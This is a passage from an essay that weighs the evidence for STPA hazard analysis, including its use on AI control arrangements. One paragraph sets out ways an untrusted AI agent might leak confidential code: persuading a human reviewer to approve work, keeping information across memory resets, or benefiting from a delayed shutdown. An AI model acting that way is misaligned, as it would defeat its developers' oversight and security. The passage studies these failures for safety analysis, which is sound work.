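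Limits don't prevent the first type of unsafe action, in which the agent fails to give a command it should give, and they can even cause it. If East loses power, for example, the agent can move only a fifth of the users until an engineer approves moving the rest. Suppose a wrong decision to move everything takes the service down for an hour, and engineers would stop four out of five such decisions. Suppose also that waiting for approval adds ten minutes to each outage in which moving everything is right. Requiring approval then reduces total downtime only if more than about one in six of the agent's proposed moves are wrong. If fewer are wrong, the router's automatic capacity check would be the better defence because it adds no delay.

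### STPA applied to frontier AI

In 2025 researchers began to use STPA on arrangements that developers of the most capable AI models might use. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, started from Korbak and colleagues' sketch of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. In the sketch, an AI company lets an agent do research with confidential code without knowing whether it can trust the agent. Another model and a human reviewer check the agent's work, the system regularly clears its memory, and a team of developers can shut it down. Mylius looked for ways the code could still leak.

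The analysis revealed several weaknesses that the sketch had not explicitly addressed. The developers might notice an attempted leak but delay the shutdown because of commercial pressure, especially if security staff lacked the authority to insist. Clearing the agent's memory might fail unnoticed because nothing confirmed that it had worked. The agent might persuade the human reviewer to approve work he would otherwise reject, or find another way to keep information between tasks. Only some of these are software faults. A test of the model would not reveal the risk of a delayed shutdown, because that depends on who can overrule whom.

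The gaps Mylius found in this safety case are weaker evidence for STPA than they seem, because Korbak and colleagues didn't intend their sketch to be exhaustive. Mylius acknowledges this and doesn't claim that other systematic methods would have missed the same factors. The analysis also followed only one of 18 hazards and four unsafe control actions, which Mylius chose for variety rather than importance. It didn't examine a real company's system, so it cannot show whether any developer has these weaknesses or whether the suggested kinds of remedy would work.

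Barrett and colleagues tested their prompts even less, using only the hypothetical intelligence agency, and did not compare their approach with any other. They covered a system in operation but not its design or training. They do point out that commands given too late or for too long are especially hard to prevent when AI acts much faster than the people in charge, a problem the prescription company shares. An agent that can move all the traffic in 30 seconds will finish long before an engineer with a ten-minute response time can object.

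### How good is the evidence?

Leveson and Thomas write in their STPA handbook that in all the many comparisons with older methods, including fault trees, STPA found every scenario the older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. They also report that in some comparisons, analysts studied a system that had already had an accident, without being told about it, and only those using STPA found the cause. This is a good test because the analysts' findings can be checked against a known cause that was hidden from them. But the claims come from the method's developer and a co-author who teaches it, and the handbook gives no figures, only references to presentations at the developers' own workshops. Finding more scenarios is also useful only if the additional ones matter.

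In a trial at a drinking water plant, Dokas and colleagues extended STPA to look for early warning signs and found 43, according to Leveson. The operators were already using six of them. Managers and staff considered 14 important enough to add to the plant's safety system. So the method gave the staff some useful new ideas, and a larger number that they decided not to adopt. Leveson doesn't report whether the 14 signs later gave warning of anything. She describes some of her evidence that such programmes are feasible as anecdotal and calls for more careful evaluations.

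Google has tried STPA on its own services. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) explains that the company adopted Leveson's approach as its systems became more complex. Google also uses a companion method, CAST, to investigate failures, including an incident in which Google Maps misnamed cities. Mylius cites a Google pilot in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects. If the analysis had been done earlier, it could have prevented at least four major incidents. This is more persuasive than a count of scenarios because the incidents were real. However, it is a judgement made in hindsight by a company that had chosen the method, and engineers who know which incidents occurred may find their causes more easily.

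The pilot suggests that STPA can be done with modest effort, but the work grows quickly with the size of the system. Mylius's model has at least 24 commands, each of which could be unsafe in four ways. That makes at least 96 questions, and analysts have to ask each one for several situations before they write any scenarios. Mylius thinks someone already working in system safety could learn the method in a few weeks, and that language models could do some of the routine work. But a language model might miss the same things the analysts missed, so if it found nothing to add, that would be weak evidence that the list was complete.

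The result also depends on who does the analysis. Mylius lists the failed memory reset as a command the system did not give. By the handbook's definitions, it looks more like a command the system gave but did not carry out. The difference is harmless here because both classifications lead to the same missing check, but the analysis will leave out any situation the analyst never thinks of.

A company can roughly estimate how many scenarios its analysts have missed by having two teams work separately. Suppose one team finds 30 scenarios, the other finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The second team found 18 of the first team's 30, or 60 per cent. If it found the same share of all scenarios, the total is 24/0.6, or 40. Together the teams have found 36, so about four are missing. The true number missing is probably higher, because two teams with similar training, like Knight and Leveson's programmers,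 tend to overlook the same things.

None of these studies measured whether STPA reduces accidents. For rare disasters, such a study is practically impossible. If a method halved the rate of an accident that happens once in 1,000 years of operation, researchers would need about 47,000 years of operation with the method and as many without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Computer service outages are far more common. If similar services averaged two major outages a year and STPA cut this to one, a one-year trial would need about 24 services with STPA and 24 without it, provided that the services were assigned at random and the outages were independent.
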